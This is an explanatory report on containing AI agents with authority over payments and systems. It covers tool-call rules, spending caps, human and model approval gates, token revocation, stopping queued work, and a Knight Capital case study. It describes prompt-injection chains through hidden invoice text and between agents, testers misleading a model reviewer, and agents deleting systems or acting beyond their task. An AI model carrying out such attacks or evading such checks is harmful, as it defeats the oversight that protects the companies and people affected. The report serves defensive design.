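Limits on an agent's actions do little to prevent harm done through what it writes, so the invoice agent has no email tool. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked every tool call against written rules, but attacks that worked through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the checks. An invoice agent that could email suppliers could promise a payment or accept new terms without calling the payment tool.

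Limits on calls can also depend on what happened earlier. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for simulated shops, airlines and telephone companies, some of which allow a change only once or only after the agent has read the record. A one-time limit could fail if, for example, a bank made a payment but its reply got lost and the agent tried again. To prevent this, their software records a call before sending it and treats a call with an unknown outcome as used up.

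Five small Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes without the rules and none with them. Sankar and colleagues also proved that their software applies the rules exactly as written, but the proof can't show that the rules are right or that the records are accurate.

### Amounts, targets and exposure

An agent's tools should let it specify as little as possible. If a payment tool takes an account number and an amount, hidden text in an invoice can trick the agent into entering an attacker's account and amount. If the tool takes only an invoice number, ordinary software can look up the supplier's account and the amount on the order. The agent might still pay the wrong invoice, but it couldn't send money to a stranger unless it could also change the account on file, so it should only be allowed to propose new bank details.

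With a daily cap, the number of payments drops out of the calculation of the largest possible loss:

exposure = cap per day × days until someone notices

If an agent can spend up to $2,000 a day and an error takes three days to notice, the most it can lose is $6,000. Checking the payments every day reduces that to $2,000. Halving the cap reduces it only to $3,000 and delays more genuine invoices. The $500 limit on each payment doesn't reduce the maximum loss, because an agent can reach the daily cap with four payments.

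The calculation holds only if the cap works as people assume:

- A cap that resets at midnight allows more than a cap on any 24 hours. Three full days can touch four calendar dates, which raises the exposure to $8,000.
- The bank has to count payments when the agent submits them. If it counts them on completion, the agent can submit ten at once before the total moves.
- The cap has to cover the account and not each agent. Five agents with $2,000 each could send $30,000 in three days.
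- The cap has to include refunds and credit notes, or the agent can give money away without touching it.

A cap on an agent's payments doesn't limit losses from a changed supplier record. Suppose a company pays a supplier $40,000 a month, and an agent replaces the supplier's bank details with a fraudster's. If the supplier complains after six weeks, the company may have sent the fraudster $60,000. If staff made those payments by hand, the agent's cap would not have applied.

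### What comes back and what goes on

An agent can't disclose an account number it has never received. The last four digits are enough for it to tell two accounts apart, and the payment tool looks up the rest. Removing fields isn't enough, though, because an agent can combine facts that are harmless separately. An agent that sees a law firm's invoices and the directors' calendars might work out that a merger is coming. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent learns based on its task.

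Limits on a task can be lost when one agent hands work to another. In an example from the same review, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a second agent, which handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The second agent has a valid credential, so it makes the payment.

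The remedy is for an agent to pass on no more authority than it received for its task, but current products offer little help with this. Surapani and colleagues examined three typical set-ups, one of them built on Amazon's agent platform, and none reliably narrowed permissions when one agent called another. A company can get most of the benefit by withholding payment credentials from any agent that accepts work from the invoice reader.

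### A command line against structured requests

An agent can make structured requests, such as "Pay invoice 1043", in which it fills in a few fields and tested software does the rest, or it can work out and type every command itself. *ANI-Gamut*, an experiment by researchers at the University of Rome Tor Vergata and Nokia, compared the two approaches on the same emulated network, where many customers' services shared about 25 machines.

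The agent worked through one of four interfaces, with the same model, instructions and step limit each time. The first was a raw command line. The next two were command lines limited to configuration commands, with a saved copy to return to, and one of these also banned particular destructive commands. With the last, the agent described the service it wanted, and software made the changes on all the machines, tested the result and reversed everything if a step failed.

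| Interface | Connect a new customer | Change a customer with 25 sites | Connect a new customer during faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw command line | 4 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Limited command line | 7 of 20 | Not reported | 2 of 4 |
| Limited command line with banned commands | 11 of 20 | Not reported | 1 of 4 |
| Structured requests | Not reported | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The change to the 25-site customer added two sites, moved two and removed one. With the command line, the agent got about 85% of the connections right every time but never finished, using all 40 of its steps and about 375,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). With structured requests, it needed three steps and about 42,000 tokens. The ratio slightly overstates the advantage of structured requests, because the command-line agent used its 375,000 tokens running out of steps, not completing the job.

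The last column covers tests in which the network was deliberately made to drop traffic and disconnect machines. An agent using the command line had to read the state of the broken network before choosing each command, and it lost track. Structured requests went over a separate channel that the faults did not affect.

No run at any level damaged another customer's service. The researchers credit the network, which keeps each customer's routes in a separate table, and they also saw agents give up instead of forcing a change through. Banning commands therefore had no such damage to prevent. The researchers expect a different result where customers share one set of rules that a careless command can wipe. A company's main firewall is often set up that way, so we can infer little from these results about the risk of letting an agent manage one.

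The samples are small. Structured requests had only ten runs, and even though all ten succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. Across all 88 reported runs, the true rate of damage could still be as high as roughly 3%. The researchers also point out that several things changed at once, including the form of the request, the automatic reversal, the separate channel and the engineering that went into the software. The experiment, which used a single model, is decent evidence that an agent does better with a well-built tool than with a bare command line, but it doesn't show which part of the tool made the difference.

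### What a review of single permissions misses

A security team usually reviews an agent by going down its list of permissions and asking whether it needs each one. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this misses an agent's ability to approve other people's access to sensitive data that it can't access itself. For example, the permissions of a help-desk agent that can't open payroll files may look harmless, even though the agent approves requests to open them and so controls who can see them.

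Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the invoice agent can add notes to a supplier's record, and a second agent reads those notes when deciding whether to approve new bank details. Hidden text in an invoice leads the first agent to write that the supplier has confirmed the change by telephone, and the second agent approves it because of that note. This happens even though neither agent exceeded its permissions and neither could have both proposed and approved the change.

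Parisel's method looks for such chains. The team lists what each agent can read and write, then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second reads something the first can write. Two agents that can message each other get arrows both ways, because a reply can influence the agent that asked. The team then investigates any path of arrows that connects an approver with an agent whose access it approves, or that joins areas the company wants to keep apart.

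In a large company there would be too many arrows, so Parisel keeps only those between agents whose powers lie far apart in the organisation. The distance between two actions is

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the level of the organisation chart at which their branches meet, counting the top as 0, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 with the sensitivity of the systems. In Parisel's example, sensitive systems in finance and engineering meet at level 1, which gives 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The example uses that value as its threshold. Two actions inside the finance department meet at level 2 or lower and can't score more than 0.0625.

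At this threshold the method would miss the invoice agent and its approver if both worked only on finance systems. A company that cares about payments would need a much lower threshold and have more arrows to check. Parisel offers a model for designers and has not tested it on a real company. The method also flags what agents could do together, even if no data takes that path.

The fix for the invoice agent is simple. Whoever approves new bank details should confirm them through a source the agent can't edit, such as by calling the phone number in the signed contract. The number must not come from the contact details, because the agent is allowed to update those.

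### What tight limits cost

Checks sometimes refuse changes that should be allowed. One of the airline checks, on baggage charges, refused 42 changes, 40 of which were correct. A company can find out how often this happens by running a new check for a few weeks in a mode that only records what it would have refused.

An agent also has to cope with refusals. In one airline task, an agent repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five attempts. Explaining refusals seems to help a little. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents without limits completed 72.7% of tasks, compared with 68.9% when refusals gave no reason and 70.9% when they named the broken rule. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% is small enough to be chance. Still, a refusal doesn't identify which of the agent's other tools is the least powerful that would do the job, as *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their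 Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes.

Limits that don't fit the job reduce task success far more. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access. The success rate of attacks hidden in what the agents read fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of them required the agent to change something. Success on telephone-company tasks, which rarely required changes, stayed at about 75%. Read-only access therefore suits an agent that answers questions about invoices but would prevent it from paying them.

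Structured requests don't cover cases their designer didn't foresee. If a supplier delivers half an order and the company agrees to pay half, a tool that accepts only an invoice number can't make that payment, so a person has to step in. Spending caps cause delays at busy times. If $7,000 of small invoices falls due on the last day of the month, an agent with a $2,000 daily cap needs four days to pay them, unless a manager approves the amount above the cap.

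Someone also has to decide whether an agent's call goes through when the check on it breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let the call through so that a faulty check would not block good work, while Sankar and colleagues' software refuses it. Refusing is better for payments, since paying an invoice late does less harm than making an unchecked transfer.

Staff who run into too many refusals will look for a way round them. OpenAI warns that limits on agents can push people towards tools with less oversight. It recommends telling operators which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

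### OpenAI's principles and the Singapore Consensus

OpenAI bases its guide on five principles: treat agents as identifiable actors, limit their authority to the task, assume that what they read is untrustworthy, enforce boundaries and observe actions, and deploy with a plan. Bengio and colleagues list ten, starting with minimal permissions and an identity that lets others trace an action to the agent. The rest cover keeping records, testing before release, resisting attacks, keeping groups of agents stable, checking an agent while it runs, being able to interrupt it, making its behaviour understandable, and human supervision.

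The two largely agree with each other, and with the joint guidance from the cyber agencies, on the limits in the invoice agent's table. Both call for a separate identity for the agent, permissions that fit the current task, and a new decision before the agent gets more permissions. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and its companion report draws on OpenAI's earlier guidance.

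They differ more on who should do the work. OpenAI writes for the customer and holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for the outcome, although a platform that stores credentials has to protect them. Bengio and colleagues divide the duties among three parties. The agent's developer builds checks that run before each call and limits how often the agent can make one, the company that deploys it decides when the agent needs new authorisation, and the cloud platform supplies an isolated environment. A company buying an invoice agent can ask its supplier about each of these duties.

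Both documents are voluntary, and neither gives a figure for a cap or for an acceptable delay in noticing errors. Bengio and colleagues consider least privilege one of the areas where experts agree most, but describe managing several agents that work together as still being researched. A company that wants dependable limits today is therefore better off with one agent and a short list of tools than with several agents that hand work to each other.

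## Human approval and when it works

The invoice agent needs a manager's approval for any payment above $500. That approval protects the company only if the request shows the manager what will happen and she has time to check it.

### What a working gate does

Suppose the agent wants to pay invoice 1043, for $3,200. A good approval gate would work like this:

1. The payment system stops the payment because it exceeds the limit. The agent doesn't choose whether to ask.
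2. The system shows the manager the supplier, the account on file, the amount, the matching order and the effect: the money leaves today, and getting it back will depend on the supplier.
3. If she refuses, she can give a reason, and the agent carries on with the other invoices.
4. If she approves, the system pays exactly what she saw. Any change to the payee, account or amount cancels the approval.
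5. The approval works once and expires at the end of the day.

The first step matters because it doesn't rely on agents to ask for confirmation, which they don't always do. When OpenAI tested its ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the agent asked 91% of the times it should have, according to the NZ Herald. Models have improved since.

Many gates fail at the second step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports about agents and file systems, found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. It gives the example of a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The agent's own explanation is not a reliable fix, because hidden text in an invoice may have influenced it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) recommends building the explanation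 from facts held by the system that grants the permission.

Based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. A manager who refuses a transfer because the supplier looks fraudulent doesn't want the agent to try a credit note next. One interviewee also approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected, which the fourth step prevents.

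Many people approve something much less specific. A manager might click "yes" under the summary "I'll pay this week's 14 invoices, $6,300 in total". That summary would look the same if one account number had changed. Approving a whole session is less specific still, because it covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

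Summaries and plans are useful. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but people evidently think about plans. A manager can approve a plan to set the direction and still see each payment above the limit.

### Four hundred requests a day

Anthropic estimates that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If an office's agents make 400 requests a day, one person needs three hours and 20 minutes to answer them at 30 seconds each. Spending five seconds on each request cuts the total to about 33 minutes, but leaves time for little more than a glance at the payee and the amount.

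People seem to work nearer the second speed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who decided on every action spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per decision. At that rate, 400 requests would take 53 minutes.

### How closely people look

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Self-reports are better evidence. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have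 to click something".

Users also trust agents more as they use them. New users let Anthropic's agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Three experiments from 2026 measured how many planted problems people caught.

| Reviewers | What researchers planted | Share caught |
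|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% |
| 36 programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Faults in code that passed the basic checks | 39% |
| 34 people outside the software industry (Yan) | Seven actions that went beyond the task | 59.6% |

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts, so the 13.6% catch rate may be too low for an engineer guarding her own servers. These factors don't explain the decline during a session as easily.

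Yan's participants had an easier task than approvers at work. They read plain descriptions of each action, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas an invoice clerk might see one bad request in hundreds. Some of their approvals of out-of-bounds actions may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might be glad of the $12 insurance that the agent added without being asked.

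The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had the closest thing to a professional reviewer's job. They knew that the basic checks didn't cover every requirement, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An approver's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she has checked properly.

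Time spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where programmers caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents didn't help. This suggests choosing approvers for their knowledge of the firewall or the supplier accounts rather than their experience with agents.

An obvious fault made programmers more attentive, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came straight after an obvious one, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The samples are small, but an organisation that plants false requests to keep its approvers alert would probably have to do so often.

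### Sending only the riskiest requests to a person

The same office could rank its 400 requests and send only the 20 riskiest to a person. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take an hour and 40 minutes, half the time needed to read all 400 for 30 seconds each. Five minutes is enough to open the order and call the supplier.

If a person reviews only the riskiest 20 of 400 requests, the other 380 go through unseen, so a good deal depends on how well the requests are ranked. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's risk score for code changes can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that later cause incidents. A ranking that good would put at most 60% of the harmful requests among the riskiest 20, because 20 is 5% of 400, half the share flagged at Meta.

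If ten of the day's 400 requests are harmful and five of them reach the top 20, an approver who reviews only those 20 and catches four does much better than one who skims all 400 and, at the rate of Anthropic's testers, catches one or two. Even a perfect approver would miss the five outside the top 20, so the office should let requests skip her review only if hard limits cap what they can do. Some requests, such as adding a payee, should go to a person whatever their score.

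Agents also differ in how much review they need, even when they are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 400 tasks a day, that is about 157 reviews for the first and 118 for the second.

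### Too much power or too many requests

Reducing the number of requests usually means giving the agent more power in advance. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. A user who gives the assistant an ordinary broad access token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository she can reach. But it needs only two of them, both read-only, to summarise the open problems listed in one repository. Attackers can exploit the rest through prompt injection, which has reportedly led an agent to publish a user's private code.

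A token with narrow permissions would have prevented that attack. But the next task may be to repair the code, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. Each step needs a new approval, and a user who wants to keep working is likely to grant more access than the step requires.

People may not commit to firm rules when they set an agent's permissions in advance. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and seldom chose "never", the answer that protects them. When the agent then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who had set no rules and decided on everything. Yan added some participants to the group with rules after the random assignment, so the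 gap is uncertain, but the rules clearly didn't settle much.

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege. The agent starts with very little authority and borrows more for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills. The cost per minute is

cost = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the power of one borrowed permission, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and each *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, which here is reading untrusted text, holding private data and being able to send things out. It is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system refuses the third at any price.

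In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction leads the agent to request one private repository a minute. It gets eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request covering 22 private repositories, while the agent is supposed to be summarising a public one. This is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts. The system refuses when the agent tries to publish something.

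Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody yet knows whether agents would use permissions sparingly or whether owners would judge combined requests better than separate ones. The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but an agent can do harm quickly, since copying a file takes seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore ban irreversible actions or require approval for each one. An organisation can already adopt part of the scheme by using short-lived credentials, and it can also combine related requests into one.

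### A second person

Changes like those in Amazon's Kiro incident normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers involved had not needed it, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon now requires that approval.

A second reviewer helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two programmers each caught 39% of hidden faults independently, together they would catch 63%. But nearly everyone misses some faults. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 75% of the faults in one task and 8% in another, so the real gain would be smaller. The second person should check something the first doesn't, for instance by phoning the supplier while the first compares the invoice with the order.

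Human approval suits rare actions that can do a lot of harm or are hard to reverse, such as changing a supplier's bank details, opening the main firewall or deleting live data, but not hundreds of requests a day. At Meta, where agents account for most of the growth in code changes, the share of changes that people review within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands waiting for review.

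### Another model

A second model can review every request without fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and the testers caught only six that it let through. Anthropic shows the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so that neither can sway it toward approval.

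OpenAI uses a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

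These reviewers also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague instruction as consent. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and they don't regard it as a guarantee of security.

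A model reviewer is a good choice for the many varied commands an agent runs in a restricted workspace, because nobody could list every dangerous command beforehand. It is less useful for payments, since ordinary software can compare an invoice with an order more reliably. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

### Delay, and checks afterwards

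Some actions can be delayed to give a person time to reject them. Meta's system does this with low-risk changes written by software, which go ahead without a reviewer if nobody rejects them during the delay. A company could hold a new payee for 24 hours and notify the supplier at the address in the signed contract. Delay also works for deletions and for payments that aren't due yet. It doesn't work for containing an attack, and it offers no protection if nobody reads the notice.

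Checking a sample of an agent's actions afterwards takes the least attention. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its 400 daily actions wrong, and a reviewer checks 20 of the 400 at random. The chance of finding at least one error is 18% on one day but 98% over 20 working days. Sampling is therefore good for noticing a steady fault but unlikely to catch a single harmful payment. It suits small, reversible actions, such as matching invoices to orders or paying known suppliers under a cap.

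Some organisations choose what to examine by looking for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an agent that responds to security alerts involving the company's coding agent by reading the original request, the approvals and the results, then passing its analysis to the security team. This finds unusual behaviour sooner than random checks would, but a company still needs some random checks because an error that looks like ordinary work sets off no alert.

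Mitchell and colleagues object that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and they want people involved while it works. They are right about actions that nobody can undo, because a later check comes too late. For a wrongly matched invoice, a check the next morning is soon enough, and it lets the manager concentrate on the $3,200 payment.

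## Revoking authority and undoing the damage

Some errors will get past both the limits and the approver. The company then has to revoke the agent's authority and repair the damage. Both go faster if someone has written down the steps beforehand, and some repairs are possible only if the company prepared for them.

### Eight steps, in order

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's cloud servers deletes a storage volume that customers were using. The person on duty should do the following:

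1. Notice the problem from a record the agent cannot edit, such as the cloud provider's own log of requests. The log also gives the time of the agent's first wrong action, and everything it did afterwards needs checking.
2. Cut off access at the systems that accept the agent's requests, by disabling its account at the cloud provider and everywhere else it can log in. Telling the agent to stop is unreliable, because it may be in the middle of a step or misread the message.
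3. Cancel whatever the agent has queued or scheduled, such as another deletion set for midnight.
4. End the access of every other agent to which it passed work.
5. Replace every key it could have read, even if the log shows no use of them. An agent may have copied a key into a file or a message that others can read.
6. Restore the earlier state.
7. Check the result. This means comparing the restored data with records kept elsewhere, and sending a harmless request with the old credential to confirm that the system refuses it.
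8. Decide whether to grant authority again, and at which level.

Revoking the agent's access normally comes before repairing the damage, because an agent that still has access may delete the restored volume again or read the new keys. An urgent repair can come first, such as cancelling a wrong payment that is due to leave the bank in two minutes.

For the last step, a sensible default is to let the agent propose changes but not make them until somebody knows why the error happened and has changed the limit that allowed it. The agent's assurance that the error will not happen again is no reason to restore its authority.

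### How long a revoked token keeps working

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies that a server invalidates a token immediately, but it allows for the change reaching some of the server's machines later than others.

A bigger delay can come from the way a service checks tokens. Some tokens are self-contained, which means that the service can verify them without asking the server that issued them. Unless the two have some other way to communicate, the service will accept a revoked token until it expires:

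further actions ≤ actions per minute × minutes left on the token

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute with a fresh 60-minute token can therefore take up to 1,200 more actions after the company revokes the token. If the company revokes it at a random point in the hour, the average is 600. Other tokens only point to a record on the issuing server. The service looks up that record for every request, so a revoked token fails the next time the agent uses it.

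| How the service checks the token | Further actions at 20 a minute |
|---|---|
| Self-contained token, valid for 60 minutes | Up to 1,200 |
| Self-contained token, valid for 5 minutes | Up to 100 |
| Live check with the issuer for every request | None, once the issuer has recorded the revocation |

Both remedies slow the agent down. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for groups of agents that work together, points out that five-minute tokens need constant renewal and that a live check adds a network request to every action. It argues that the live check is worth the delay in most cases. A company could reasonably use short tokens for reading data and live checks for payments and deletions. Hard limits also help, since an agent with a $2,000 daily cap can't make 1,200 payments of $500 no matter how long its token lasts.

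Many agents also hold a refresh token, which their software exchanges for new access tokens. Under the standard, a server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's software can then fetch a new access token. The company should therefore revoke the refresh token. The server should then cancel the access tokens from the same grant, but some servers can't, and on those the last access token works until it expires.

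The server's reply can also mislead, because it sends the same success code whether it has revoked a token or never recognised it. Someone who pastes in the wrong token will see a success message while the agent carries on. The harmless test request in step 7 would reveal the mistake. Under the standard, the server accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token, so a security team needs another way to revoke it, such as the service's administration page, and should find it before an emergency.

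### Work that is already under way

Revoking every token still leaves the work that the agent has already handed over. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent puts a job in a queue and reserves something at an outside provider. The company cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's program exit. The job is still in the queue, so another program picks it up and turns the reservation into a completed action. Each sign of success is real but shows less than it seems to:

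| What the company sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task system confirms a cancellation | It has accepted the request to cancel | Work that had already started finishes |
| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Timers, queued jobs and other agents carry on |
| The issuer revokes the token | That token is no longer valid there | Other credentials made from it still work, and services finish requests they have accepted |

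Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at each system that carries out actions. Once the fence is up, the system rejects anything that depends on the withdrawn authority, including jobs the agent queued earlier. In their tests, which used no outside providers, adding the fence stopped an action the agent had already scheduled, while cancelling a task or withdrawing the authority centrally did not. They also propose that the shutdown end in one of three results: finished, not finished or unknown. If a provider doesn't respond, the result is unknown, and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

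A company should keep a list of the queues and schedulers an agent can reach, because nobody will remember them all during an emergency. Some services offer no way to cancel or even look up a request, and an agent should have less authority in those services.

Whether the company can still stop an action depends on how far it has got. In their November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain that revocation blocks requests the agent has yet to send, but only the service that received a request can cancel it. If a payment request has timed out, it is unclear whether the money left, so they advise counting the payment against the task's limit until the service reports what happened.

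The stop buttons in software for building agents have the same weakness. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks and found that some actions could still take effect after a cancellation in all six. *Airlock* (2026) compares similar controls and notes that in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep working after a cancellation.

Stopping an agent should also withdraw all its pending approval requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run agents, describes a fault in which a user stops the agent while an approval request is still on the screen, and the step runs if someone then clicks "allow". A manager clearing her approvals after lunch could therefore restart part of an agent that a colleague had shut down.

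### Agents further down the chain

An agent that delegates part of its work may also pass on a credential, and revoking the first agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens held by other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a monitoring system that detects suspicious behaviour should invalidate tokens along the whole delegation chain at once.

One way to do this is to make the later credentials depend on the first agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat credentials, which work only while the agent that delegated them keeps proving that it is still active. If the proof has to arrive every 30 seconds, the other agents lose access roughly half a minute after the company cuts off the first. The company doesn't need to know which agents those are, which is useful because an agent may have delegated work that nobody recorded. However,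 a network fault that delays the proof would also stop agents that had done nothing wrong.

Cutting off everything below the agent can also do harm. Suppose an invoice agent and a travel agent both send work to the same currency-conversion agent. If the company shuts down the invoice agent and revokes everything connected to it, the currency-conversion agent loses its access and travel bookings stop. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing single links between agents, so that a shared agent keeps its access as long as it has another valid authorisation. Zhu and Wang add that the shared agent must explicitly switch to the authority it gets from the travel agent. Otherwise, it might use that authority to finish the invoice agent's work.

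For a small company, the simplest solution is to give each agent its own helpers. The company can then cut off an agent and all its helpers together, without working out which tasks belonged to which agent.

### When the harm takes seconds

None of this would have helped PocketOS, whose data disappeared in nine seconds. Even if revocation works perfectly, it prevents only later actions. For actions that do all their damage at once, the company has to arrange a way to recover before it grants the authority.

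If the agent's credential can delete both the data and the backups, the backups don't protect against the agent's errors. The copies should be in an account that the agent can't log in to, and staff should practise restoring them. The company also has to keep them long enough. If it keeps daily backups for seven days and notices a corrupted table after ten, every copy contains the error. Restoring an old copy also removes correct changes made since, so it helps to keep a separate record of each new booking or order.

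Delaying permanent deletion, as Railway does for 48 hours, helps only if the agent can't shorten the delay or empty the bin. The company will also pay for two more days of storage, but that is cheap for the protection it gives.

Some routers and firewalls can automatically undo a configuration change after a set time, such as ten minutes, unless someone confirms it. This is most useful when a change cuts off the engineer who would have to repair it. It also works for a change that exposes a database, if an engineer or an independent test checks for forbidden connections before confirming it. Letting an agent confirm its own changes would remove most of this protection. An intruder could still copy data during ten minutes of exposure.

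**Payments that can be recalled.** A company can have its agent schedule payments for the next working day, so that anyone who spots an error by evening can cancel the payment before it is sent. After that, the chance of recovering the money depends on the payment method. Under the rules of ACH, the American network for ordinary bank transfers, a sender can request the reversal of a duplicate or misdirected payment within five banking days, though the recipient may have spent the money. Instant payments are generally final, so an agent should rarely have access to them.

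Some harm can't be undone. Zhou and Zhang point out that a refund can compensate for a wrong purchase, but nobody can recall information that an agent has already sent to a stranger. Closing a firewall port doesn't retrieve copied files, and replacing an exposed password only limits its future use. Being able to restore an earlier state is therefore a poor reason to let an agent send sensitive data on its own.

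### Knight Capital, August 2012

The best-documented example of a company that couldn't stop its own software is Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The software was an ordinary order router and involved no AI. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the market's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

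The router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

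On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the switch on and started the old function. Without the counter, the function kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million.

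Knight had several chances to stop it:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account in which the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but reaching it triggered nothing. At the average rate that day, Knight's unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million a second.
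- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had controls that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when profits or losses passed a limit, but it had not linked any such control to the router.

The attempted repair made things worse. Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, without first disconnecting the router from the market. This left the faulty old function on those servers too, and incoming orders activated it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

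A company that gives an agent control over money can avoid both failures cheaply. The payment system should stop accepting the agent's requests when the agent reaches a limit, without waiting for a person to understand the cause. Staff should also know that they may disconnect the agent before investigating. A rule such as "disconnect if nobody can explain the payments within two minutes" would probably have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars.

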